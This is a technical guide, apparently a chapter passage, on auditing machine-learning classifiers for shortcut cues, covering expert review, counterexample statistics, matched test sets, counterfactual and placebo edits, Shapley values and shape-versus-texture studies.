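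1. **Choose the reviewers.** Recruit at least two domain experts who will work independently, and someone who knows how the data were collected. Social scientists are useful when a cue may reflect access to care or cultural habits.
2. **Prepare the pairs.** Check that each pair changes the model's output, and set the rules for excluding poor images in advance. Report how many pairs each rule removed.
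3. **Add controls.** Include pairs in which the generator reproduced the image without changing the prediction, pairs with a known alteration such as a small colour shift, and some repeated pairs with the sides swapped. These measure false reports, missed differences and consistency.
4. **Hide the answers.** Randomise the order and conceal the model, its predictions and which pairs are controls.
5. **Collect descriptions first.** Let the experts use their own words, then group the terms without looking at which model or prediction they belong to.
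6. **Ask for a prediction.** Before revealing the direction of an effect, ask the experts which way it should go and why.
7. **Measure agreement between the experts.** Calculate kappa for each attribute, and report the raw counts too.
8. **Judge relevance.** Reveal the results, consult the person who knows the data, and classify each feature as genuine, spurious or undecided. Record disagreements instead of forcing a consensus.
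9. **Confirm on new data.** Test the proposed explanation on patients who played no part in suggesting it.

Raw agreement can be misleading for rare attributes. Suppose two experts each report a difference in hair in 10 of 100 pairs, but only five pairs are on both experts' lists. They agree on 90 pairs, the five where both saw a difference and the 85 where neither did. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The kappa values that DeGrave and colleagues report compare each dermatologist with a classifier, so they don't measure whether the two dermatologists noticed the same attributes.

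The unchanged pairs are controls that help interpret how often experts report each feature. If experts report pinker skin in 40% of the real pairs and 15% of the unchanged ones, a large part of the apparent effect may come from the generator or from the experts' expectations. With few controls, the rate of false reports remains uncertain. If experts report no differences in 50 unchanged pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. After the review, each named feature is specific enough for an auditor to add it to an input or remove it and measure how the model responds.

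## Testing whether the model uses a suspected cue

After the expert review, an auditor has a list of named cues and needs to find out which ones the model uses. The easiest test is to compare the model's accuracy on inputs where the cue agrees with the label and inputs where it doesn't. Stronger evidence comes from a test set in which the cue is equally common in every class, and from data collected elsewhere. But all of these tests compare different patients or texts, which may differ in more than the cue. Only adding or removing the cue in the same input, while keeping everything else fixed, directly measures how much the model relies on it.

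### Counterexamples, and how many are enough

The comparison should be between inputs with and without the cue that have the same label. Even then, a gap may arise because the patients without the cue have milder disease, as with chest drains.

A good result is also easy to overrate, because counterexamples are scarce. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on *n* counterexamples. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this happening would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence:

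upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ *n*)

If the model classifies all 25 counterexamples correctly, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 11.3%. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 counterexamples with no mistakes, and getting it below 1% takes 299, or 473 if the model makes one mistake. In the hypothetical X-ray dataset, each counterexample group makes up 2.5% of the images, so an auditor would need about 12,000 X-rays to find 299 for one group. The formula assumes that the images are independent, so ten X-rays of one patient provide less information than one X-ray from each of ten patients.

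Even a very low error rate does not rule out reliance on the cue. Removing a tag might lower the predicted probability of disease from 99% to 70%, which leaves the answer unchanged. In a case with fainter signs of disease, the same tag could change the answer. Auditors should therefore compare probabilities as well as answers.

### Hip fractures and matched test sets

An auditor can break the link between a cue and the label by choosing which images to test. In the hypothetical dataset, the auditor keeps 25 images from each of the four groups. On these 100 images, the model that uses only the tag gets 50% right, while the model that uses signs of disease still gets 95%. To break the link for several cues at once, the auditor can pair each sick patient with a healthy one who has similar values for all of those cues.

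*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to a classifier of hip X-rays. The data included 23,602 images, 3% of them with a fracture, along with five facts about the patient (age, sex, body-mass index, pain and any recent fall) and details of the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Networks predicted every one of these variables from the X-ray better than chance. They identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. Their AUC for priority orders was 0.79, about the same as for fractures.

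| Test set | Images | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Random selection, half with fractures | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

Once fractures were equally common across the patient and hospital variables, the classifier did not do measurably better than guessing. The 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so it may still have had a little genuine skill. The random-selection control shows that neither the smaller test set nor the higher share of fractures caused the drop.

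Matching can also make the task harder. The matched patients without fractures were older than average for that group, and age-related changes in their bones might have made the images harder to read. This added difficulty is unlikely to explain a fall to 0.52. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an earlier hip-fracture classifier by Gale and colleagues, using that classifier's own test data, and its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching. That data had fewer variables to match on, but the result shows that a classifier can pass such a test.

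Some of the matched variables, such as age and a recent fall, are real risk factors for a fracture. They are still a poor basis for a tool that helps doctors read X-rays, because the doctor already knows them and may count the same evidence twice. In a simulation, combining the classifier's output with the patient variables as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the variables together.

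A matched test covers only recorded variables and does not show which of them the model used. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, so the classifier could have used the scanner, the urgency of the order or several variables together.

### What a drop at a new hospital means

Data from a new site can expose cues that nobody recorded, because many details of data collection change at once. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside sources than on new X-rays from the sources they were trained on.

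The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that mixed the two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. When each source was tested separately, its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than the other, and ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed set. Much of the network's 0.931 could therefore come from recognising the hospital. Any auditor whose test data come from several sources can compare the AUC on the mixed set with the AUC on each source without collecting new images.

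A model can perform worse at a new site even if it doesn't rely on a shortcut. Suppose a model uses only genuine signs and detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. It will detect 88% of cases at a hospital where 80% are severe, but 67% at one where 20% are severe. Different scanners can also make a genuine sign harder to see, and the two hospitals may define the disease differently. An auditor can check these explanations by comparing cases of similar severity, or by having one group of doctors relabel images from both sites.

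The absence of a drop can also mislead. Two of Zech and colleagues' five comparisons showed no significant difference, but both used the Indiana data, where the confidence intervals were wide (one ran from 0.644 to 0.807). A cue may also work equally well at both sites, as happened with COVID-19.

### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out how they worked. The networks are long out of date, but the study is still useful because the researchers combined several tests and checked rival explanations. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, but the figures here come from the preprint.

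The first training set resembled those in the earlier work. Its 408 positive X-rays came from scientific papers and websites, and its 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. The positive and negative images in the second set also came from separate collections, though this set seemed safer because all its images came from the same region of Spain.

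DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on one dataset and measured an AUC of 0.995 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.70 on a second dataset. When they trained on the second dataset instead, the AUC was 0.992 on new images from its sources and 0.76 on the first dataset. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their apparent skill. The AUCs near 1 were also suspicious in themselves, because patients can test positive in the laboratory without visible signs in the lungs.

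The researchers tested several other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the networks' complexity did not explain it. The X-rays from scientific papers might have shown unusually clear disease, so the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop persisted.

The researchers then looked for the cues in two ways. First, they used heatmaps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. Second, they trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a genuine sign, but also the side markers and the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label, so the alterations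 included most of what the classifiers used.

Finally, the researchers edited the suspected cues directly, swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image. They measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of COVID-19 to the probability of no COVID-19. The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85, which moved the odds from about one in a million to roughly even. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, but its predicted probability of COVID-19 was still about 99%. The marker had a large effect on both images but was not the only cue.

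Any pasted patch might disturb a network, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They calculated a *p*-value from the results:

*p* = (*r* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of random swaps and *r* is the number with a larger effect than the marker. For the positive image, none of the 1,000 random swaps had a larger effect, so *p* was about 0.001. For the negative image, four did, so *p* was 0.005. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, raised the log odds by 6.57 (*p* = 0.005).

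Each *p*-value applies to a single image and shows that the marker mattered more than most patches of the same X-ray. To measure how much the marker mattered on average, an auditor would need to repeat the swap on many images.

The study also found that performance on outside data can partly depend on shortcuts. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam achieved an AUC of at least 0.949 at the other sites. If either feature is related to COVID-19 in both the training and outside data, a classifier can use it without losing accuracy. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is a reasonable inference, although they did not measure how much each cue contributed.

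Later work suggests that much of the problem came from how people assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks designed to detect specific cues. These networks could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports AUCs of 0.79 to 0.82 for its model on four clinical datasets. These figures are lower than the early claims but much more consistent, though sex or age could still contribute to the results on all four datasets.

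### UNMASK and shortcuts in text

Editing X-rays by hand is slow. *UNMASK* automates the process for text classifiers, from suggesting cues to testing whether a model uses them. Its main experiment concerned natural language inference, the premise-and-hypothesis task described earlier. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as "the hypothesis contains 'never', 'no', 'not' or a similar word". Other steps repair faulty code and merge duplicates.
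2. The program runs every rule on 5,000 examples and tests whether the pattern is associated with a label, correcting for the large number of tests. A pattern survives only if the association also appears in a separate 30% of the examples. This reduced 625 suggestions to 10.
3. A pattern goes forward only if the classifier gives the associated label more often on counterexamples than on texts without the pattern.
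4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning. The rule confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks that the correct label is still the same. The researchers then measure how the classifier's output changes.

The strength of association in the second step is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the label with the pattern ÷ odds of the label without it

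The odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains a negation word, such as "never". About 53% of pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 28% of pairs without one. These figures describe only the data, so they don't show whether a classifier uses negation words.

For the final step, the researchers calculate the average change in the probability of the associated label:

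change = probability after the edit − probability before the edit

A pattern counts as used if the edits lower the probability by more than three percentage points on average and the *p*-value is below 0.01. The tests covered two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, each trained three times on the task. By this criterion, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table shows five of the patterns.

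| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implied | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Open | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
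| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

All ten patterns had passed the counterexample test for both models, but four of them no longer looked like shortcuts in RoBERTa after the researchers edited the texts. RoBERTa may have mislabeled those texts because of something else they had in common.

*UNMASK* cites the last row as evidence that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses a pattern. That principle is right, but the row is weak evidence for it. The average drop of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9-point drop for negation words, and the test had only 27 pairs. *UNMASK* estimates that the test had about a one in three chance of detecting such an effect. The pattern is better described as unconfirmed than as unused. The evidence for a difference between BERT and RoBERTa is stronger, since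 both received the same edits and RoBERTa's results were consistent across all three training runs.

The same procedure found no shortcuts in BERT classifiers of film reviews. The ten patterns selected in each of two datasets had average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of these patterns had enough examples to test, and none had a significant effect. This is expected because the patterns were genuine sentiment words such as "superb" and "awful". An edit that preserves the meaning must keep the review positive or negative, probably by using a similar word. The result suggests that BERT did not depend on those exact words, but it may still have used the language of praise and criticism. The classifier was trained only once on each dataset.

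In a third experiment, on toxic online comments, the edits confirmed all ten patterns. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 66 percentage points. But an insult is often the reason a comment is toxic, so it is doubtful that this cue is spurious. Edits can show that a model uses a cue, but people still have to decide whether the model should use it.

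### How edits mislead

An edit may change an example's meaning as well as the cue, so small effects need a check that the edits kept the correct label. A person reviewed 100 of the accepted *UNMASK* edits and found that 94 had kept it. Five of the six failures were among the 50 language inference edits reviewed, and these had shifted the meaning slightly, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". A classifier that becomes less sure of a contradiction after such an edit may be right. If 10% of edits turned a contradiction into something else, a perfect classifier's average probability of "contradiction" would fall by 10 points, more than the measured effect of negation words. The shifts were subtle, so their real influence was probably smaller. RoBERTa also responded weakly to some of the same edits, which suggests that changes in meaning don't explain all of BERT's results.

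When a text contained more than one of the ten patterns, the language model usually removed them all, so the measured change is an upper limit on what each pattern contributed. For toxic comments, the researchers also removed one pattern at a time, and the effect of interjections on BERT was no longer significant.

Editing tools can leave traces in images. For example, a blurred rectangle where a tag used to be is itself a cue, and may be unlike anything in the training data. Generated images look more realistic but, as with the skin-cancer counterfactuals, may include changes that the classifier doesn't use. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid this problem by not using a generator. For an image classified as healthy, their method finds a similar one classified as diseased and identifies the pixels that are enough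 to produce that prediction. It then shifts part of the healthy image towards those pixel values until the prediction changes.

This keeps the edit close to the classifier's own behaviour, but the result may not look like anything a doctor would see. Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit does not require clinical realism, which is true if the aim is to find any small change that alters the prediction. Their argument is less convincing when the aim is to learn what the classifier does with ordinary patients, because networks can react strongly to inputs that never occur in practice.

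Auditors should try both inserting and removing a suspected cue. Inserting it, as in the spurious score described earlier, tests whether it can push a prediction towards a label, while removing it tests whether existing predictions depend on it. Removal may have little effect even when the model uses the cue, because another cue may support the same answer.

### Placebo edits

The random patches in the COVID-19 study are an example of a placebo edit, a change of the same kind and size that leaves the suspected cue alone. The effect of the cue is then:

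cue effect = average change from cue edits − average change from placebo edits

If painting over a tag lowers the model's predicted probability of disease by 12 points, and painting over an equally large piece of empty background lowers it by 5, the tag accounts for about 7 points of the drop. Both edits should use the same images, so that differences between patients cancel out.

The placebo has to resemble the real edit. Altering a random patch of lung is a weak placebo for altering a side marker, which is small, bright and sharp-edged. A better placebo would replace the marker with one of similar size and brightness that is equally common in positive and negative images. If the classifier reacts only to the marker associated with COVID-19, brightness can't explain the reaction. If the real edit uses a tool to fill in the area behind a removed object, the auditor can apply the same tool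 to a nearby area that contains no object. If it uses a generator, the auditor can have the generator reproduce the whole image with the cue still present.

For text, the natural placebo is a paraphrase that keeps the pattern. Rewriting a sentence may make its style smoother or its words more common, and a classifier could respond to either. *UNMASK* tests whether the average change differs from zero, which does not separate the pattern's effect from the effect of rewriting. Adding paraphrases would take little extra work, since the existing rules could confirm that the pattern was still there.

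### Cues that nobody can edit out

Some attributes, such as age, affect so much of an image that an auditor can't remove them and leave the rest unchanged. They may also be genuinely related to the disease, so a difference in accuracy between old and young patients is hard to interpret. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) propose a test for such cases in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. Developers train a network to predict both the diagnosis and the attribute, and vary how strongly training encourages or discourages encoding the attribute. If the gap between groups changes as well, a shortcut is a likely cause.

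Brown and colleagues applied the test in radiology and dermatology, and found cases where shortcuts did not cause the unequal performance. In those cases, removing information about the attribute may not help the patients who receive worse predictions. The test requires retraining, so it provides evidence about a training procedure and dataset more than about one finished model.

### When a cue spreads through the network

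Auditors can also intervene on a network's activations instead of its input, but the timing matters. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that a cue's influence can persist after someone removes it from its original location inside the network. They compared each image with a copy that lacked the cue. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, then let the network finish its calculation. They measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

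share removed = (original score − score after replacement) ÷ (original score − score without the cue)

Suppose a class scores 8 with the cue and 3 without it. If replacing the activations in an early layer lowers the score to 3.5, the replacement has removed 90% of the cue's effect. If the same replacement in a later layer lowers the score only to 7.5, it has removed 10%.

The researchers tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer on Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, and on UrbanCars, where the cues are the background and an accompanying object. In 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the network and dataset, the replacement stopped working at some layer and did not work in any later layer. This typically happened 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, information from the cue had usually spread to activations elsewhere. The sample included only images in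 which removing the cue clearly lowered the class score, so the percentages do not measure how often networks use such cues.

The paper's subtitle refers to classifiers that "keep using visual cues after they are removed". Here, "removed" means removed partway through the calculation, not from the image. When the cue is missing from the image from the start, it cannot affect the calculation, and the researchers used such images as their reference for a prediction without the cue.

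Even so, removing a cue from a finished image can be imperfect. The reference images for Waterbirds and UrbanCars combined the original object with a different background or left out the accompanying object. When Wang and Lu instead removed the cue with an editing tool, the predictions still differed from those on the reference images by 36% of the original gap on Waterbirds and 41% on UrbanCars. Traces of the editing may explain part of the remaining difference. If an auditor intervenes on activations in a late layer and finds no effect, that is weak evidence that the network ignores the cue. The auditor should repeat the test in earlier layers and compare the results with those from editing the input.

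## Measuring how many genuine features a model uses

Auditors need to measure directly how many genuine features a model uses, because removing suspected cues one at a time may not reveal it. If the model's predictions barely change, the model may still rely on a spurious cue that nobody suspected. It may depend on a single genuine feature, which makes it fragile whenever that feature is hidden. Or it may use several cues that can replace one another, so that removing any one of them has little effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes a similar gap in evaluations of methods for preventing shortcuts, which usually confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut but not that it uses meaningful features instead.

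### Breadth across the dataset and within one prediction

A model can use many features overall but only one in each image. For example, one model might base each prediction on a single feature, with each of ten genuine features deciding 100 of 1,000 images. Another might give all ten features equal weight in every image. Averaged over the dataset, each feature accounts for 10% of either model's output. But hiding the feature that the first model uses in a particular image removes all of that model's evidence and only a tenth of the second model's.

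An index that ecologists use to describe the diversity of species can express this difference:

effective number of features = 1 ÷ Σ *p*ᵢ²

Here *p*ᵢ is feature *i*'s share of the total contribution, regardless of whether the feature raises or lowers the score. If four features have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the effective number is about 1.9, because one feature dominates. In the example, the effective number is 10 for both models when calculated from the dataset averages. When it is calculated for each image and then averaged, it is 1 for the first model and 10 for the second. An auditor should report both the dataset-level and per-image figures.

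The count depends on how people divide and name the features. For example, Delavari and colleagues verified several retinal features that overlap, so counting them separately would overstate how many distinct features the model uses. Merging features that nearly always change together is safer. The auditor should exclude spurious cues from the count but report their shares alongside it.

### Redundant signs and Shapley values

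To calculate these shares, an auditor might remove each feature and record the drop in the score. This fails when features are redundant. Suppose a model predicts "disease" if it finds sign A, sign B or hospital tag S, and a patient's image contains all three. Removing any one leaves the other two, so the prediction stays the same and each feature seems to contribute nothing, even though each is enough to produce the prediction on its own.

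Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this problem by measuring a cue's effect in every possible combination of the others. SHAP, the explanation method that Sun and colleagues tested on chest X-rays, estimates these values. For cue *i* among *n* cues, the Shapley value is:

φᵢ = Σ [|*C*|! × (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*C* with *i*) − *v*(*C*)]

The sum covers every combination *C* of the cues other than *i*, including the empty one. *v*(*C*) is the model's output when only the cues in *C* are present, and |*C*| is the number of cues in *C*. The weight is the probability that exactly the cues in *C* come before *i* if we add all the cues in random order.

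For sign A, the calculation is:

| Cues already present | Weight | Change when A is added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 |
| S | 1/6 | 0 |
| B and S | 1/3 | 0 |

A therefore gets 1/3, and by symmetry so do B and S. Whichever cue comes first triggers the diagnosis and receives all the credit, and each cue comes first in a third of the possible orders. The three values add up to 1, the full change in the output.

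Shapley values divide up the credit but don't show how the cues work together. A model that requires at least two of the three cues, or all three, would give each cue the same value of 1/3:

| Test | Any one cue is enough | Two are needed | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each cue | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Remove one cue | Still "disease" | Still "disease" | "Healthy" |
| Remove two cues | Still "disease" | "Healthy" | "Healthy" |
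| Tag alone | "Disease" | "Healthy" | "Healthy" |

A model can use several genuine features and still rely on a shortcut. The original model uses two genuine features, but it diagnoses disease in a healthy patient whose image carries the tag. DeGrave and colleagues audited real skin-cancer classifiers that responded both to established signs of melanoma and to lighting.

### Four measurements

Each of the following measurements covers something that the others can miss:

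1. **Single and joint removal.** Remove each feature, then pairs and larger groups. A small effect from each single removal and a large effect from a joint one indicates redundancy.
2. **Each feature alone.** Keep one feature and remove the rest. This shows which features can produce the prediction without help, and it is the most direct way to expose the tag in the example.
3. **Conflict.** Combine features that point to different classes and see which one determines the answer.
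4. **The unexplained share.** Measure how much of the output remains without the named features, and how much is missing when only they are present.

The last measurement needs two formulas:

left after removal = [*v*(everything except the named features) − *v*(nothing)] ÷ [*v*(everything) − *v*(nothing)]

missing when kept alone = [*v*(everything) − *v*(named features only)] ÷ [*v*(everything) − *v*(nothing)]

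If an auditor of the example model has identified A and B but not the tag, the first result is 100% and the second is 0%. A and B are enough to produce the diagnosis when they are the only cues present, but the model can also make it without them. Reporting only the second result would make the list of features look complete even though it omits the tag.

Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Ten features require 1,024 versions of each image, and 20 require more than a million. Auditors can instead estimate Shapley values by sampling random feature orders, and remove features together only when they seem likely to replace one another. All these tests also require edits that remove a feature cleanly and placebo edits for comparison.

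*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows how redundancy can hide shortcuts from a simple test. Alavi planted eight shortcuts in photographs of cats and dogs, then randomised one at a time and counted how often the network's answer changed. In three of five training runs this test found nothing, because the other shortcuts were enough to keep the answer the same. A test that measured the change in the network's score found all eight. The score test works when cues add up, because losing one lowers the score even if the answer doesn't change. In the disease example, removing one cue doesn't change the score either, and the redundancy shows only when the cues are removed together.

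### Several shortcuts in one model

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study models with more than one shortcut. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each of these matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and both are mismatched in only 0.25%.

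The table shows how far accuracy on images with mismatched cues fell below average accuracy on a mix of images like the training set. Group reweighting concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss and needs labels for the shortcut.

| Training | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Reweighting, background labels only | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
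| Reweighting, object labels only | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Reweighting, both labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With ordinary training, mismatching each cue separately produces drops that add up to 26.5 points, but mismatching both together produces a drop of 69.2 points. An auditor who tested only one cue at a time would greatly underestimate the problem. Correcting one shortcut also made the network do worse when the other was mismatched, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Li and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble, which largely avoids this by training a separate last layer for each type of altered image and combining the outputs. Developers have to know the types of shortcut in advance to use it.

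Li and colleagues describe the dilemma as one shortcut becoming stronger when developers weaken another. Alavi's analysis suggests that the network may instead lose support that the weakened shortcut happened to provide. Suppose the car contributes 3 points to a network's score, the background 4 and the object 2. A mismatched cue subtracts its points, and the network is right when the score is positive. When only the background is mismatched, the score is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the network is right. If developers then stop it from using the object, the score becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the network is wrong. Accuracy on these images falls although the weight of the background has not changed. When both cues are mismatched, the same change raises the score from −3 to −1.

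An experiment on bird photographs with two planted shortcuts, the background and a watermark, showed this pattern. Removing the network's reliance on the background lowered accuracy on images with a mismatched watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing its reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a mismatched background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Yet worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after the background correction, to 85.8% after the watermark correction, and to 98.2% when training addressed both. A wider gap after a correction therefore does not by itself show that a model relies more on the remaining shortcut. The auditor should change that shortcut directly and compare the effect on the score before and after the correction.

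A model can also learn multiple shortcuts that nobody planted. Many of ImageNet's training photos of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to the validation images, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The network also lost accuracy when they altered texture or backgrounds.

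### Shape and texture in conflict

The longest-running argument over which features image classifiers use concerns shape and texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images in which the two disagreed. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures to make 1,280 images in 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four of the tested networks classified correctly. For each network, and for human observers, they calculated:

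shape bias = answers matching the shape ÷ (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The convolutional networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

The researchers then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a random painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn to use shape, and the bias toward texture came largely from the training data.

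BagNets helped explain why the original data encouraged this preference. Brendel and Bethge introduced these versions of ResNet-50, which process an image only as a collection of small patches and cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. The table gives top-5 accuracy, which is how often the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring guesses. Each network was tested on the kind of images it was trained on.

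| Network | Largest patch | ImageNet | Restyled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches are enough to do well on ImageNet, but they are much less useful when texture is unreliable. This is evidence about the dataset and doesn't show that an ordinary ResNet-50 ignores larger shapes, which it can also use.

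The conflict test is similarly limited because it identifies the stronger cue when texture and shape disagree, but gives little information about how much a network needs each cue in ordinary images, where they agree. If texture contributed 51% of the evidence in every image and shape 49%, the network would classify every conflict image by texture and its shape bias would be zero, even though it used both cues almost equally.

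The images also favour texture in some ways. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the texture can carry colour and fragments of shape. The human observers chose their answers from icons showing object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

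Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the ratio does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they recognised on average only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the original conflict images. Restricting the choice to the test's categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%, so part of the measured preference concerned classes that the networks would not have chosen without the restriction.

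Their alternative dataset presents shape and texture in separate images, which gives a clearer measure of sensitivity to each cue. Networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. But the shapes come from one set of ten classes, such as clocks, and the textures from another, such as strawberries, so the gap may partly reflect differences in how hard the classes are to recognise.

### Suppressing shape, texture and colour separately

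Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a removal test. They took 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories and suppressed one type of feature at a time:

- For global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- For texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges.
- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

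They measured the share of its original accuracy that each network retained, and tested 20 people on the same images.

| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
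| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people. Disrupting local shape hurt the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than weakening texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. When they suppressed two types of feature at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

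The pattern also varied by field. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, except for chest X-rays, which have none. Networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Results from ordinary photographs are therefore a poor guide to how many features a medical classifier uses.

The alterations were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison between shape and texture. By the researchers' own image measurements, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical version of the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling could simply mean that shuffling removed more of the feature it targeted. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression is incomplete and that shuffling adds artificial block edges.

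Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on a common scale. They described each image with a fixed set of handcrafted measurements, without using any of the networks under test, and calculated how well these measurements separated the categories:

*J* = spread between categories ÷ spread within categories

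damage = 1 − *J*(altered images) ÷ *J*(original images)

If *J* falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. The researchers then compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with a smooth warping of the image, which disrupts shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy after blurring than after warping. This reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking and suggests that the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

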